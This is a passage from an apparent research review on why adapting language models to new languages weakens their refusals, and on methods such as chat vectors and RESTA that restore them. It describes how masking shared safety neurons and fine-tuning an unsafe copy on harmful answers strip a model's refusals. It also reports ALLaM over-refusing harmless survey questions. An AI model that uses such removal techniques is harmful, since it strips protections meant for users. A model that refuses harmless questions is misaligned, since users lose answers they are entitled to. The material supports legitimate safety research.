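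This finding can be consistent with the poor separation that Wang and colleagues and Ivanova report, because the measurements differ. Ivanova used a clustering measure of how far apart and how compact the two groups are across all dimensions at once. It was 0.356 for English and only 0.065 for Tajik. Two groups can overlap in most dimensions and still be in the right order along one of them.

It is less clear whether the right order means that the model recognises harm. The harmless requests in this dataset come from a general instruction collection and the harmful ones from safety tests, so the score may partly reflect differences in subject matter. A model might also react to a few alarming words without understanding the sentence. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested often could not state the goal of a harmful request in a low-resource language. Qwen may also have had trouble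 recognising harm in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of the harmful requests and 39.8% of the harmless ones.

The paper's title overstates its results. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that decides when to add the direction, and gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Among the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had mistaken 93.7% for harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly flagged 67.8% of such requests, but adding the direction did not make the model refuse. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. So failure to act on recognised harm may explain many of Qwen's remaining failures but few of Gemma's. The paper's conclusion claims only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

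### How equal damage can look unequal

The lower scores in weaker languages affect adaptation in a way that makes the four explanations harder to tell apart. Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 0, and that scores for harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 3 in English and 1 in Thai. The model would then refuse 99.9% of harmful requests in English and 84% in Thai.

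Suppose further training lowers every score by 1. The refusal rate then falls by about 2 percentage points in English, to 97.7%, and by about 34 in Thai, to 50%, even though scores fell by the same amount in both languages.

General forgetting can therefore produce the same pattern we would expect if refusal depended on English output. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to measure the scores as well as the refusals.

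Adaptation might also raise the Thai scores. If training on Thai text makes the model process Thai requests more like English ones, harmful Thai requests could move closer to the level at which the model refuses. The net result would depend on whether this gain in refusal from better comprehension was larger than the general loss.

### Shared safety pathways

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, concluded that models largely share safety information across languages. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for connections inside the model that might carry this information. They compared English with Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Thai, Swahili, Hungarian, Afrikaans, Italian and Nepali.

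The researchers started with individual neurons, the separate numbers inside each layer's feed-forward module. For each language, they ranked neurons by how much they contributed to refusals of harmful requests, and dropped those equally important for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to become active together on harmful requests, or if changing one clearly changed the other. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. A language's shared pathways are those that also appear in English.

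Miao and colleagues tested whether the pathways matter by replacing these neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests in the non-English languages, as judged by GPT-4o on two translated benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | No change | All pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
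| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 77.4% | 79.0% |

Masking the same number of random pathways changed compliance by less than 3 points. Masking only the small share of pathways that each language has in common with English had a large effect, so refusal in these languages seems to depend heavily on pathways the model also uses in English. Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with, and masking those pathways reduced their safety more.

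In Qwen, oddly, masking the shared part damaged safety more than masking all the pathways that contain it. Perhaps masking all the pathways left the model less able to write a harmful answer. The paper also gives different starting rates for the same models in different places, possibly because the averages cover different languages. The large difference between masking the pathways and masking random ones is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

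A training experiment with Gemma 2 9B supports the idea that languages share a refusal pathway. Miao and colleagues trained the model to refuse in several languages, updating only the pathway weights, and left out one language at a time. Compliance with harmful MultiJail prompts in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, averaged over five languages. Refusal training in some languages can therefore improve refusal in another. Damage could probably spread between languages in the same way, but the experiment did not test training on harmless text.

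### Which explanations fit the measured losses?

General forgetting is the best explanation for safety losses in English. OLMo 2's English safety score fell after continued pretraining on each of five other languages, and Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B complied with many more harmful English requests after tuning on Portuguese or Hindi. Better comprehension of Hindi cannot explain why a model answers more harmful requests in English. Switching to a language with little refusal training cannot explain much of the loss either, because Hawkins and colleagues saw tuned models answer English prompts in the language of the tuning data in only a small number of cases.

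An older comparison also suggests that further training overwrites some of the parent's safety training. *Chat Vector* (2023) reports the average share of unsafe replies across seven categories for Traditional Chinese versions of Llama 2 13B. The share was 7.9% when the developers continued pretraining the chat model and then fine-tuned it. It was 3.4% when they put the base model through the same two steps and then added the chat vector, which carries the parent's post-training. That post-training can evidently work in a model adapted to Chinese, and it worked better when the developers added it after the Chinese training. The figures don't show how safe the original chat model was on the same test.

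Li and Lee found that toxicity rose with Chinese prompts and hardly at all with English ones, which fits the idea that refusal is tied to English output. Other chat behaviour in their study also changed mainly with Chinese prompts. When someone asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original Llama 2 chat model gave an orderly answer in English. After Chinese pretraining, the model answered in Chinese and kept repeating that the city had a long history and rich cultural resources. Such repetition is typical of the base model, in whose output 80% of four-token sequences were duplicates with Chinese prompts and 84% with English ones. Chinese pretraining moved the chat model's repetition about 65% of the way back to the base model's level with Chinese prompts, but only 7% with English ones.

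Repetition has nothing to do with refusal, so much of what the model learned in post-training may have been tied to English replies. But the adapted model's truthfulness score fell more in English than in Chinese, which doesn't fit that explanation, and equal damage can look unequal for the reason given above. The cleanest evidence comes from the four commercial models that Nawal and colleagues told to stop answering in English, because nobody had retrained those models. Harmful answers rose by 7 points, which shows that the language of the reply matters, but an effect of that size would explain only a small part of the largest increases after tuning.

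Better comprehension remains a more plausible explanation for Hausa than for Portuguese, but the two-category results of Hawkins and colleagues cannot test it.

The missing chat template can contribute only when developers train on plain text, but refusal also fell after instruction tuning, which normally keeps the template. Plain-text training also harmed chat behaviour unevenly, as OLMo 2 lost far more of its instruction following than of its safety score. Damage to the template's markers seems to be a minor part of the problem, since restoring the markers alone did not help Yamaguchi and colleagues' Llama model follow instructions. Training that keeps the template would test its role more directly.

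None of the four explanations accounts for every result. Several of Hawkins and colleagues' models complied with fewer harmful requests after tuning, and Llama 3.2 3B became less safe in English but not in Danish or Greek. The unadapted models also differ in how refusal fails, as the leftover failures in Qwen and Gemma show, so one explanation may not fit them all.

Only Hawkins and colleagues measured adapted models, but they used only English prompts and did not add or remove the direction to see whether refusal changed. If someone repeated the measurements with prompts in the adapted language, a fall in the harmfulness scores would point to forgetting. If the scores held steady or rose while the model refused less, the problem would more likely be in how the model turns recognition of harm into a refusal in that language.

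## How safe are the regional models that have been released?

Outside researchers have tested several released regional models, with very different results. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers almost four times as often as its parent model, the chat version of Gemma 2. The Llama version of SEA-LION gave unsafe answers about half as often as its parent. Researchers have tested other regional models but not their parents, so we cannot tell whether adaptation made those models more or less safe.

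Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025. None of the tests covers a release as recent as the Qwen-based SEA-LION v4.5.

### What the tests count as unsafe

The tests for Kazakh, Indonesian, Thai and Bulgarian build on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of risky prompts from 2023. Researchers translated the prompts, usually replacing foreign names and places with local ones, and added questions about their own countries.

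In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models with 3,786 questions in Kazakh and 4,383 in Russian. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting refusals as safe and assessing other replies with a list of yes-or-no questions. A balanced statement or general information could also count as safe, and a false statement could count as unsafe, so the score is broader than a compliance rate. To detect over-refusal, the researchers made a third of the Kazakh questions harmless but alarming in wording.

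Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, used 2,014 prompts in formal Indonesian and a separate set of 500 that native speakers checked in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three local languages. GPT-4o again judged the replies, but under a stricter rule. One "yes" to a question about possible harm made a reply unsafe, whereas in the Kazakh test a reply could fail some criteria and still count as safe. Scores can therefore be compared within each test but not between the two.

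The table compares the percentage of unsafe answers from each regional model with that of its parent's chat version, even where the developers may have started from the parent's base version.

| Regional model | Parent's chat version | Language and number of prompts | Judge | Regional model | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KazLLM 1.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Kazakh, 3,786 | GPT-4o | 25.2% | 14.1% |
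| | | Russian, 4,383 | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 15.3% |
| | | English | GPT-4o | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| KazLLM 1.0 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Kazakh, 3,786 | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| | | Russian, 4,383 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| | | English | GPT-4o | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Sherkala 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Kazakh, 3,786 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| | | Russian, 4,383 | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| | | English | GPT-4o | 4.0% | 1.7% |
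| SahabatAI 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Formal Indonesian, 2,014 | GPT-4o | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| | | Colloquial Indonesian, 500 | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Formal Indonesian, 2,014 | GPT-4o | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| | | Colloquial Indonesian, 500 | GPT-4o | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | not tested | Formal Indonesian, 2,014 | GPT-4o | 8.5% | – |
| Sailor2 8B | parent not named | Formal Indonesian, 2,014 | GPT-4o | 36.7% | – |
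| BgGPT 2.6B, 9B and 27B | not tested | Bulgarian, 3,978 | Llama Guard 3 | 1.6%, 0.7% and 0.4% | – |

### Two models that did worse than their parents

The smaller KazLLM model did worse than Llama 3.1 8B in all three languages, and the difference was largest in Kazakh. If the KazLLM model answered all the harmless Kazakh questions safely, about 38% of its answers to the remaining Kazakh questions would be unsafe.

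Part of KazLLM 8B's weakness in Kazakh was probably there before the adaptation. The model was 19.7 points less safe in Kazakh than in English, while Llama's gap was 12.4 points. By the calculation used earlier for four refusal rates, KazLLM inherited 12.4 points of its gap and adaptation added 7.3. These figures are rough, because the new dataset is in Kazakh and Russian and the English scores may come from a different mix of questions. A different mix would distort the inherited part more than the added part.

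SahabatAI's result is worse relative to its parent model. Its full name includes "gemma2-9b-cpt", which suggests continued pretraining of Gemma 2 9B. If its developers started from the base version, they failed to replace Gemma's refusals rather than eroding them, though the outcome is the same for an Indonesian user.

Some of SahabatAI's unsafe answers may be poor advice rather than compliance with a harmful request. For prompts about misinformation, one of the judge's criteria is whether the reply covers a topic best left to a certified expert, such as a doctor or lawyer. An accurate answer about medicine could be rated unsafe for that reason alone.

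Azmi and colleagues also separated commands from questions, which comes closer to measuring compliance. Unsafe replies to commands were 6–8% for SahabatAI and 1–2% for GPT-4o. These percentages fit the paper's totals only if they are shares of all replies, rather than of replies to commands. Commands made up about 17% of the smaller prompt set and 23% of the larger one, so SahabatAI would have answered between a quarter and a half of them unsafely, and GPT-4o between 4% and 12%. The breakdown covers only three models, not including Gemma.

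### Models that matched or beat their parents

Sherkala and the larger KazLLM were about as safe in Kazakh as the corresponding Llama models, and Sherkala was also about as safe in Russian. These differences were less than about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 4,000 questions. Sherkala gave more unsafe answers than Llama in English.

Sherkala and KazLLM 8B are the same size, come from the same model family and serve the same language, but their safety scores in Kazakh were 12 points apart. Sherkala's developers gave it their own safety training, which may explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, Llama can be adapted to Kazakh without a large loss of safety.

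Size might explain why the 70B version of KazLLM retained its safety and the 8B version did not. In the Thai test discussed below, larger models were also safer than smaller ones in the same family. But the 13B version of OLMo 2 lost more safety than the 7B version after continued pretraining, so developers can't rely on size to prevent safety loss.

The favourable result for SEA-LION depends on which model Azmi and colleagues tested. Their results table calls it "SEA-LION-v3-9B", which would normally mean the Gemma version, but a footnote gives the checkpoint as Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT. The model gave about half as many unsafe answers as its parent if the footnote is right, but more than twice as many as Gemma 2, its parent if the table is right. The footnote is more believable because it names a specific file, as the neighbouring footnotes do. The confusion may have started with Ng and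 colleagues, who once mistakenly call their Llama model "9B".

If the tested model was the Llama version, merging it with its parent cannot fully explain the result, because the parent was less safe. SEA-LION may also have learned some of its caution from Gemma's answers in its instruction data. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B generated about 5 million of the 7.3 million examples in the second round of tuning, and the 9B version of Gemma was the safest model in the Indonesian test. Another possibility is that SEA-LION made fewer factual errors in Indonesian, which this test would count as better safety. Ng and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right, because they used SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, and a public English leaderboard, and published no separate safety score from either.

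The widest set of comparisons between adapted models and their parents is for Thai. In *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,954 malicious Thai prompts to 24 models and averaged the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that models adapted to Thai or other Southeast Asian languages were not consistently safer or less safe than the original multilingual models. They suspect that the outcome depends on the training data, especially on whether developers included safety examples and filtered out harmful text, but they didn't test this.

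The Thai results are also not fully independent of the developers. One of the paper's four authors worked at SCB 10X, which makes the Typhoon models. Eight of the 24 tested models are tuned for Thai, and most of those are Typhoon models. About 19% of the prompts come from data already used to train Typhoon 2 for safety. This overlap could make the Typhoon models look safer than they would on new prompts.

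### High scores without a parent to compare

SeaLLMs v3 7B was the second-safest of the ten models in formal Indonesian, behind Gemma 2, and Ukarapol and colleagues found it comparable to closed commercial models in Thai. Its developers started from Qwen2's base version, so Qwen's safety training probably contributed little to its refusals. The Indonesian study tested Qwen2.5 7B, a later model than SeaLLMs' parent, and found that it gave unsafe answers to 21.1% of prompts.

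Neither test measures whether SeaLLMs is still helpful, because both contain only risky prompts. Ukarapol and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add harmless ones.

BgGPT, a Bulgarian family adapted from Gemma 2, has the highest safety scores of the regional models. In *Schützen* (2026), a test in Bulgarian and German, its three sizes answered 98.4% to 99.6% of the Bulgarian prompts safely. Only Claude 3.7 scored higher than the 27B model. The 27B model declined less often than some of the other models and more often gave harmless general information, so a high safety score on this test does not imply a high refusal rate.

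BgGPT may be very safe, but even a score of 99% is weak evidence of that, because Llama Guard 3 judged the full set and seems to miss most unsafe Bulgarian replies. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 1,462 replies from all the models that could handle Bulgarian. It agreed with people 88.1% of the time, but its average recall over the safe and unsafe categories was only 52.5%, barely above the 50% it would get by calling every reply safe. The published figures imply that people marked about 11% of the sample as unsafe and that Llama Guard caught only about 7% of those cases.

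In the German half of the study, LLäMmlein 7B, which its developers trained on German from scratch, gave safe answers to 84.6% of prompts, the lowest score in either language. A model trained from scratch has no parent whose safety training it could lose, but its developers have to supply all of that training themselves.

### Cendol and the claim that English safety carries over

An older set of Indonesian models is sometimes a counterexample to the idea that adaptation weakens safety. In *Cendol*, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) claim that safety from pretraining in a language such as English carries over to Indonesian, even without safety fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that uses people's preferences between answers).

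According to Azmi and colleagues, the tests behind this claim were translated versions of TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. Neither measures refusal. The claim also concerns safety from pretraining, which does not normally teach a model to refuse. The safety that carried over to Indonesian was therefore more likely a tendency to avoid false or hateful statements than a tendency to refuse.

It is also unclear how much safety training Cendol had. Azmi and colleagues describe it as an early effort at safety alignment that relied on 187 examples, which its developers have not released. These examples may not have been used to train the models behind the claim, but the claim is hard to reconcile with this description.

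Azmi and colleagues wanted to include Cendol in their test but left it out because its answers were too poor to evaluate. Cendol therefore provides no evidence for or against the drop in refusals found in other models.

### General harms and local harms

The available results give little evidence that regional models handle local dangers better than their parent models do. Such an advantage would be plausible, even in a model that had become worse at refusing ordinary harmful requests, because its developers have trained it on local text and may have written safety examples about local matters.

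For the same model, Ukarapol and colleagues found that prompts about Thai culture and society consistently drew more harmful answers than general prompts in Thai. In the Kazakh and Russian test, questions about politics, history, ethnicity and law in the two countries generally had the highest share of unsafe answers. In the Indonesian test, the three worst areas were local matters, misinformation and harm from relying on a chatbot.

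These comparisons may overstate the effect of local topics, because the local prompts may be harder for reasons unrelated to Thailand. The general Thai prompts are mostly translations from an English dataset that has been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on similar questions. Many of the local prompts are new, and the researchers generated some with Grok 3 specifically to provoke harmful answers.

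The general and local parts of the test are also not clearly separate. Azmi and colleagues adapted an English prompt that asked for a negative generalisation about Africans by changing the target to Papuans. Prejudice against Papuans is a sensitive matter in Indonesia, but the prompt still belongs to the general part of the test.

*Schützen* found no such pattern in Bulgarian, although it concludes that most models did noticeably worse on region-specific content. None of the six models with a breakdown gave unsafe answers to more than 1% of the Bulgaria-specific prompts, and most did worse on at least one general category. The 9B and 27B versions of BgGPT gave no unsafe answers to the 315 Bulgaria-specific prompts, while the multilingual models gave between one and three each. *Schützen* takes this as evidence that BgGPT is better aligned with local norms, but such a small difference could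 be chance, and Llama Guard may have missed some unsafe answers.

### Is SahabatAI better than Gemma on local harms?

The Indonesian test allows a direct comparison of one pair of models, SahabatAI and Gemma, although Azmi and colleagues did not make it. They report that SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to between 25% and 45% of the prompts on local matters, depending on the language variety. They give only an overall score for Gemma, but that is enough to set an upper limit on its rate of unsafe answers to the same prompts.

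SahabatAI was less safe than Gemma on local harms too, even if all of Gemma's unsafe answers were to local prompts. Gemma gave about 105 unsafe answers to the 2,014 prompts in formal Indonesian. About 920 of those prompts concern local matters, so its unsafe rate on them was at most about 11%. In the smaller set, where about 123 of the 500 prompts are local, the same calculation gives a maximum of 18% in formal Indonesian and 20% in colloquial Indonesian.

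One reason may be that SahabatAI has learned more about Indonesian traditions and answers questions about them more freely. An answer counts as unsafe on the test if it presents the supernatural as scientifically proven. Indonesian training text may contain many sincere accounts of spirits in Kuda Lumping, a Javanese trance dance, and the model may repeat them as fact. Gemma may have learned less about the dance and give a vaguer answer. If this explanation is right, training on local text without matching safety examples can make a model score worse on a local safety test.

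SahabatAI was also less safe in informal speech. Its unsafe rate on the same 500 prompts rose from 13.6% in formal Indonesian to 19.8% in colloquial Indonesian, while Gemma's rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. SahabatAI's rate was higher still in two of the country's largest local languages, at 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. SEA-LION's rose from 11.0% in formal Indonesian to about 25% in both languages. GPT-4o's stayed between 9% and 12% across all four varieties, so translation does not seem to have made the prompts much more dangerous. The researchers did not test Gemma or Llama in Javanese or Sundanese, so it is unclear how much of the weakness the regional models inherited.

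*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) also argues that tests for Southeast Asia need local authors. Its 13,830 prompts cover 1,338 cultural topics. The benchmark mainly evaluates safeguards, meaning systems that screen prompts and replies for harm, so its results don't show how a regional chat model compares with its parent. But it could supply local prompts for that comparison.

### Whose rules define a local harm?

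People mostly agree that a model should not help someone steal a bank PIN, but they agree less about many of the local prompts. In the Indonesian test, models are supposed to refuse to advocate independence for any part of the country. The Thai test has a category for content that might offend or undermine reverence for the monarchy, and the researchers left those 65 prompts out of the public version to comply with Thai regulations. They also based some prompts on a government guide to good manners. A low score may mean a model breaks a national law or a social convention, and some users would not want a model to enforce either.

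Models can also be too cautious about such subjects. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared refusal rates on 29 sensitive questions, about matters such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 47 ordinary ones. ALLaM 7B, an Arabic-specialised model, had the largest gap, refusing the sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often, compared with an average of 11.5 points for instruction-tuned models.

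This is evidence of over-refusal, since a survey question about religious tolerance is not a harmful request. It doesn't show how ALLaM responds to requests for help with fraud or violence, because a model that declines to say what most Jordanians think about gender equality could still write a scam message.

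## Which adaptation methods preserve the original safety training?

When Geng and colleagues adapted Llama 2's chat model to Thai with a method called TransLLM, human raters found that it complied with only 2.69% of harmful Thai requests. However, the adapted model writes every answer twice, first in English and then in Thai. Other methods add no work once the model is in use, but some preserve less of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have tested the others only in English or only for toxic language.

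Several of these methods restore the parent model's safety training after the language training, as ElChat's merging does. Others try to protect it during the language training, as Li and Lee did by freezing whole layers, and others remove risky examples beforehand. None requires developers to write their own refusals in the adapted language.

### Adding the chat vector

A developer adds the chat vector, the parent's chat weights minus its base weights, to the adapted base model. The sum is the same for every weight. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version, so post-training raised it by 0.12. Training on Chinese text then lowers the base weight from 0.50 to 0.41. In the new chat model, the weight is

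0.41 + (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.53

If the developer had trained the chat version on Chinese instead, that training would have altered the 0.62 directly and might have erased some of the 0.12. Adding the vector afterwards restores the full 0.12, but it may no longer have the same effect because the surrounding weights have also changed.

*Chat Vector* tested this on Llama 2 13B after continued pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The researchers took about 2,200 unfinished passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of English web text, and had GPT-4 translate them. More than half came from the subset most likely to provoke toxic text. Perspective API, a public rating tool, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

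| Model | Average toxicity score | Toxic continuations, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model after Chinese pretraining | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| The same, then instruction tuning | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The same, with the chat vector and no tuning | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Chat model after Chinese pretraining | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| The same, then instruction tuning | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The paper labels the last column as a percentage, but the numbers must be fractions, because a rate of 0.01% is impossible with 2,200 prompts, where a single toxic continuation is about 0.05%. The chat vector therefore cut toxic continuations from about 8% to 1%, while the two models that started from the chat version produced them for 3% to 4% of prompts.

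In the test of unsafe replies, 3.4% of replies were unsafe from the model with the chat vector and 7.9% from the chat model that was trained further. A third model had the same Chinese pretraining and instruction tuning as the first but no chat vector, so it had none of the parent's post-training. On average, 21.4% of its replies were unsafe. All three models wrote at least 99.9% of their replies in Chinese, so answering in English does not explain the low rate with the chat vector.

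Even so, the method's main drawback is that the model answers in English. The researchers also tried the vector on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, an existing Chinese model, at full and half strength. At half strength, the weight in the example above would be 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47. The unsafe rates below are averages over the test's seven categories.

| Version of Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Replies in Chinese | Unsafe replies |
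|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, full vector | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Pretraining, half vector | 99.9% | 16.2% |
| Pretraining and tuning, no vector | 100% | 1.7% |
| Pretraining and tuning, full vector | 48.1% | 0.6% |
| Pretraining and tuning, half vector | 100% | 0.4% |

Without instruction tuning, halving the vector made the model answer in Chinese, but its unsafe replies rose from under 1% to 16%. Much of the full vector's apparent safety may have come from the model replying in English, although half a vector also carries less of the safety training. After instruction tuning, the model with the half vector answered in Chinese and gave few unsafe replies. However, the instruction-tuned model was already fairly safe without any vector, so adding one could improve its safety only slightly.

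The loss in general ability was modest. GPT-4 graded the 7B models' answers out of 10. The original chat model scored 7.91 in English and 5.23 in Chinese, and the version with the chat vector scored 7.04 and 6.58. A version with pretraining and tuning but no vector scored 6.33 in Chinese and only 1.64 in English.

Breeze, a Taiwanese adaptation of Mistral 7B, has a vocabulary of a different size, so the researchers left out the token tables. They added the rest of the vector multiplied by 0.5.

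### DIPLomA: the same idea for Basque, Welsh and Swahili

Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, applied the chat vector to newer parents and to languages with much less text. They made 20% of the continued pretraining text English, to limit forgetting, and multiplied the vector by an adjustable number α:

θ(new chat model) = θ(adapted base) + α[θ(chat) − θ(base)]

The main DIPLomA results use α = 1, which leaves the chat vector unscaled. The adapted base model was Llama-eus, which is Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on 531 million words of Basque. DIPLomA was compared with two models tuned on 261,000 machine-translated Basque instructions plus some English ones. Native speakers judged the Basque replies, including replies to 100 harmful prompts, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

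| Model | Safe replies, Basque | Safe replies, English | Instructions followed, Basque | Replies in correct Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent chat model | 7% | 94% | 15% | 37% |
| Parent chat model, tuned on translated instructions | 23% | 90% | 45% | 58% |
| Adapted base, tuned on the same instructions | 5% | 15% | 42% | 76% |
| DIPLomA | 55% | 94% | 69% | 79% |

The last two models had the same Basque pretraining and differed only in where their chat ability came from. The one trained on translated instructions was unsafe in both languages. The one that used the vector was as safe as the parent in English and much safer in Basque. It also followed instructions better and wrote slightly better Basque.

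Still, DIPLomA gave a safe reply to only 55 of the 100 harmful Basque prompts, with a margin of error of about 10. Adding back all of Llama's English-centred post-training therefore did not make the model refuse as reliably in Basque as in English. The parent's score of 7% is also hard to interpret, because the rating instructions had a third category for replies that nobody could assess, and the parent wrote correct Basque barely a third of the time. Some of the improvement may come from replacing nonsense with proper refusals.

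The other results are better, but only GPT-4o judged them. On translated prompts, safe replies rose from 21% to 86% in Welsh and from 26% to 79% in Swahili, while English safety stayed at 95%. In Basque, GPT-4o rated 62% of DIPLomA's replies as safe, somewhat more than the 55% rated safe by the native speakers. The choice of parent model seems to matter more than its size. With the same method, Gemma 2 2B reached 85% in Basque, compared with 62% for the much larger Llama model.

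The vector alone did not protect safety or instruction following in English. When Sarasua and colleagues left English text out of the pretraining, the share of safe replies in English fell from 94% to 72%, and the share of English instructions followed fell from 76% to 10%. The share of safe replies in Basque rose from 62% to 72%, but with 100 prompts that difference could be chance.

A smaller α improves the language but somewhat weakens chat ability. At α = 0.6, 88% of replies were in correct Basque, compared with 79% at α = 1, while instruction following was best at α = 1. Sarasua and colleagues give no safety scores for the values in between. A developer who lowers α to improve the Basque should test refusal again, given what happened to the untuned Chinese model at half strength.

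### RESTA: a vector for safety alone

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) propose RESTA, a method that repairs a model after fine-tuning using a vector that covers only safety. A developer can calculate this vector without the base version of the parent model.

The developer begins by deliberately making an unsafe copy of the parent, fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Such training mostly removes refusal and leaves other abilities in place, so subtracting the copy from the original should give mainly the weight changes responsible for safety. Half of that difference then goes into the adapted model:

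θ(repaired) = θ(adapted) + 0.5[θ(chat) − θ(unsafe copy)]

Before adding the safety vector, the developer can set a random 30% of the changes from fine-tuning to zero and multiply the rest by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, so that their total size stays roughly the same. Earlier work had found many such changes redundant. The safety vector may have more effect when fewer of them interfere with it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested language adaptation by tuning one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on about 50,000 Chinese instructions mixed with 50,000 English ones, and another on a similar mix of Hindi and English. They tuned three more copies, one each on English instructions, code and mathematics. They also wrote 550 harmful questions, called CATQA, and had a language model translate them into Chinese and Vietnamese, with human corrections.

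Averaged over the five kinds of tuning, RESTA reduced harmful answers to CATQA from 33.6% to 12.2% in models tuned with small adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.3% in models with all weights tuned. On the Chinese questions, it reduced harmful answers by 17.4% with adapters and 24.5% with full tuning, and on the Vietnamese questions by 26.2% and 21.4%. These reductions are probably in percentage points, since the paper describes the improvements in the two languages as similar.

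The averages don't isolate the Chinese- and Hindi-tuned models, and none of the models had been adapted to Vietnamese. The 100 harmful questions used to derive the safety vector also came from CATQA, so the training and test data overlap somewhat. This overlap can't explain the whole effect, since the share of harmful answers also fell on three other question sets, from 18.6% to 5.1% with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full tuning.

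Researchers disagree about how much RESTA reduces a model's other abilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the repaired models kept most of their performance on the tasks they were tuned for. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) reports a substantial loss in mathematical reasoning when RESTA was applied to models tuned for the same five purposes. A developer would therefore need to retest the model's ability in the adapted language as well as its refusals. RESTA also requires creating and storing a model that answers harmful questions freely. These experiments involved instruction tuning, so they don't show whether the vector would work after billions of tokens of continued pretraining.

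### InstructionCP: keeping the chat template

Continued pretraining normally drops the chat template, which is one possible reason for the loss of chat behaviour. In *InstructionCP*, Chen and Lee (2024) kept the template of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They put each piece of Chinese text in the assistant's turn, followed by the end-of-turn marker, and left the user's turn empty. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it learns to produce Chinese where it would normally answer a user.

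Two models were trained on the same 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, one with the template and one without it. The toxicity scores below come from ToxiGen, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Test | Parent chat model | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Toxicity score, English | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
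| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| MT-Bench, Chinese | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| MMLU exam, English | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| TMMLU+ exam, Traditional Chinese | 43.0 | 41.3 | 41.9 |

The toxicity score for Chinese replies nearly doubled without the template, but whether that matters to users depends on the score's unit, which Chen and Lee don't state. If it is a fraction, toxic replies rose from 14% to 26% without the template and to only 16% with it. If it is a percentage, all three rates are below 0.3% and the differences could come from a handful of replies. The paper's table of reply languages prints 90% as 0.90 under a percent heading, which suggests the scores are fractions. But Li and Lee measured 0.22% for Llama 2's chat model on a similar Chinese test, which suggests they are percentages.

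In Li and Lee's experiments, models that replied in Chinese more often also wrote more toxic text. But here, the model trained with the template replied almost entirely in Chinese and was less toxic than the model trained without it, which replied in Chinese half the time. The model trained with the template could also still converse in English, while the other often wrote irrelevant text and could no longer end a conversation. Training with the template therefore seems to matter a good deal for chat behaviour, even though restoring the template's markers afterwards did little for Yamaguchi and colleagues' Llama model.

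However, the training text was unusual because it came from instruction datasets, with each question and answer split into separate texts. Chen and Lee found that the method worked with instruction data that the model already predicted well (a perplexity of 15 or less). Such text probably resembles the model's own answers, so training on it changes existing behaviour less than training on web pages would. The model may also learn less about the language from it, and the two exam scores fell slightly. Smaller languages may have neither the instruction data nor a parent model that predicts them so well.

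The later published version, by Chen, Hwang and Lee (2025), repeats the claim that the method retains the effects of training on human preferences. The toxicity scores only partly support this claim because they don't measure refusal. Chen and Lee also adapted Llama 3 to Japanese with 70 million tokens. Its Japanese conversation score rose from 4.9 to 6.6, but they report no safety score for it.

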